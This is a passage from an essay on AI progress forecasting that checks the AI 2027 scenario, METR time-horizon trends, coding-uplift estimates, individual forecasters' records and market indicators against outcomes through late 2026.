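The authors have since checked their story against events. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 74.5 percent by mid-2025, when they had predicted 85.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above their $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion some four months late.
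- METR's 80% horizon was on pace at 1.04 times the speed of one central trajectory. Against the trajectory they had actually shown readers, which contained a graphing error, it was at 0.66.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the increase may have come from dropping its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where results had fallen well short. The project says its biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI, because the scenario had expected far more people to call the technology a major problem.

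The scenario's next test comes at the end of 2026, when a central trajectory at its speed puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Even the generous estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 7 to 10 hours, is roughly four doublings short of that. Naam's figures for real research tasks inside companies are far shorter still.

*AI 2027* looks accurate on another measure, how much AI speeds up AI software research. The scenario put this at a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and thezvi called this several months ahead of the scenario. But AI itself contributed a factor of only about 1.7, so progress on this measure is close to the scenario's schedule but not clearly ahead of it.

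If a scenario is four doublings too optimistic about time horizons but about right on research speed, it must have assumed the wrong link between the two. The forecasters have moved toward this view. In August they said the time horizon has "huge weaknesses" as a method for setting dates, because nobody knows which horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

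They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their target is the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that it will be 20 at the target, and that the excess doubles every five months. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the target date is May 2028.

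The forecast's weak point is its starting value for uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the forecast date forward to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of at most 1.2, which would delay the date to spring 2029, though METR thought 1.2 was too low. Uplift is closer to what the forecasters care about than a time horizon is, but it is much harder to measure.

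AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. These dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group is somewhat reassured that estimates from horizons, uplift and revenue were similar, but the same people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

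### Where experienced forecasters went wrong

Ajeya Cotra is a useful example because she forecasts well and publishes her mistakes. She came third among 421 participants in a forecasting survey about AI in 2025. In January 2026 she forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but Claude Opus 4.6 soon made that forecast look doubtful. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she called it much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

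Besides the faster pace, her reason was that longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can split up a month-long project, and one that takes a person years consists almost entirely of shorter jobs. If agents can reliably complete 80-hour tasks, teams of them might be able to keep working on projects of almost any size. She doubts this will work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well may itself take two months.

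GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon confirms that her first forecast was too low, but her second could still be too high. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model released at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours, and METR's error bars will be too wide to distinguish that from 100 hours.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expected slower progress than METR found, although he is not an AI sceptic. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he put the chance of Anthropic's forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 coming true at about 6 percent. He thought it would require time horizons to double in less than a month, but he expected a doubling time of about five and a half months. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is faster than he expected but much slower than the pace he thought Anthropic's forecast required.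 *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 that hadn't appeared by November.

The survey in which Cotra did so well shows a pattern across many forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports these medians and outcomes:

| Question about the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
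| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

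The forecasters were mostly young AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted benchmark results well, but they predicted only half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

That last result suggests one reason why accurate short-term forecasts do little to settle when AGI will arrive. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the training company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much one can learn from a benchmark score about how close AGI is. Two people can therefore agree on every score for next year and still differ by 20 years on when AGI will arrive.

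Confident predictions of imminent AGI have fared worst. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the year, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. Another forecast, which it marks as false, gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025.

Sceptics often mistake a current weakness for a limit. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released, Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. He meant reliability above all, and models are still unreliable, but anyone who read his headline as a forecast of capability would not have expected most of the rise in METR's curve.

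### Markets instead of benchmarks

Some commentators avoid the chart. The political writer Richard Hanania regards AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Hanania says people who share this view prefer market indicators, while those who expect boundless prosperity or extinction listen to people in the industry. He quotes a critic's reply that METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth, which implies that transformative AI is near. He then cites Naam's evidence that such graphs can mislead.

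The critic's three trends are less independent than they seem, because METR's original suite includes the RE-Bench tasks. They are also subject to the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, since a steep benchmark trend implies an early date only to someone who already accepts that benchmarks track the capability being forecast.

Markets are an attractive source of forecasts because investors lose money when they are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates should be high if investors expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction soon, because people would have less reason to save in both cases. They found no sign of such expectations in interest rates at the time.

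Share prices reflect what investors believe, and some of those investors are studying METR's chart, so a rise in AI shares doesn't independently confirm the trend. A fall wouldn't refute it either. After the crash of 2000, online commerce kept growing, as Meeker had suggested in her slides that it would, even though many people who had bought shares because of that growth lost their money.

Revenue is better evidence than share prices because customers pay for what AI does now. It has grown faster than even the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey expected. The AI Futures Project now uses revenue as one of its three methods, having found that the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the project's forecasters assumed it would grow only five- to sevenfold a year as it approached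 limits. Sceptics have long asked them to make the same adjustment to the capability curve.
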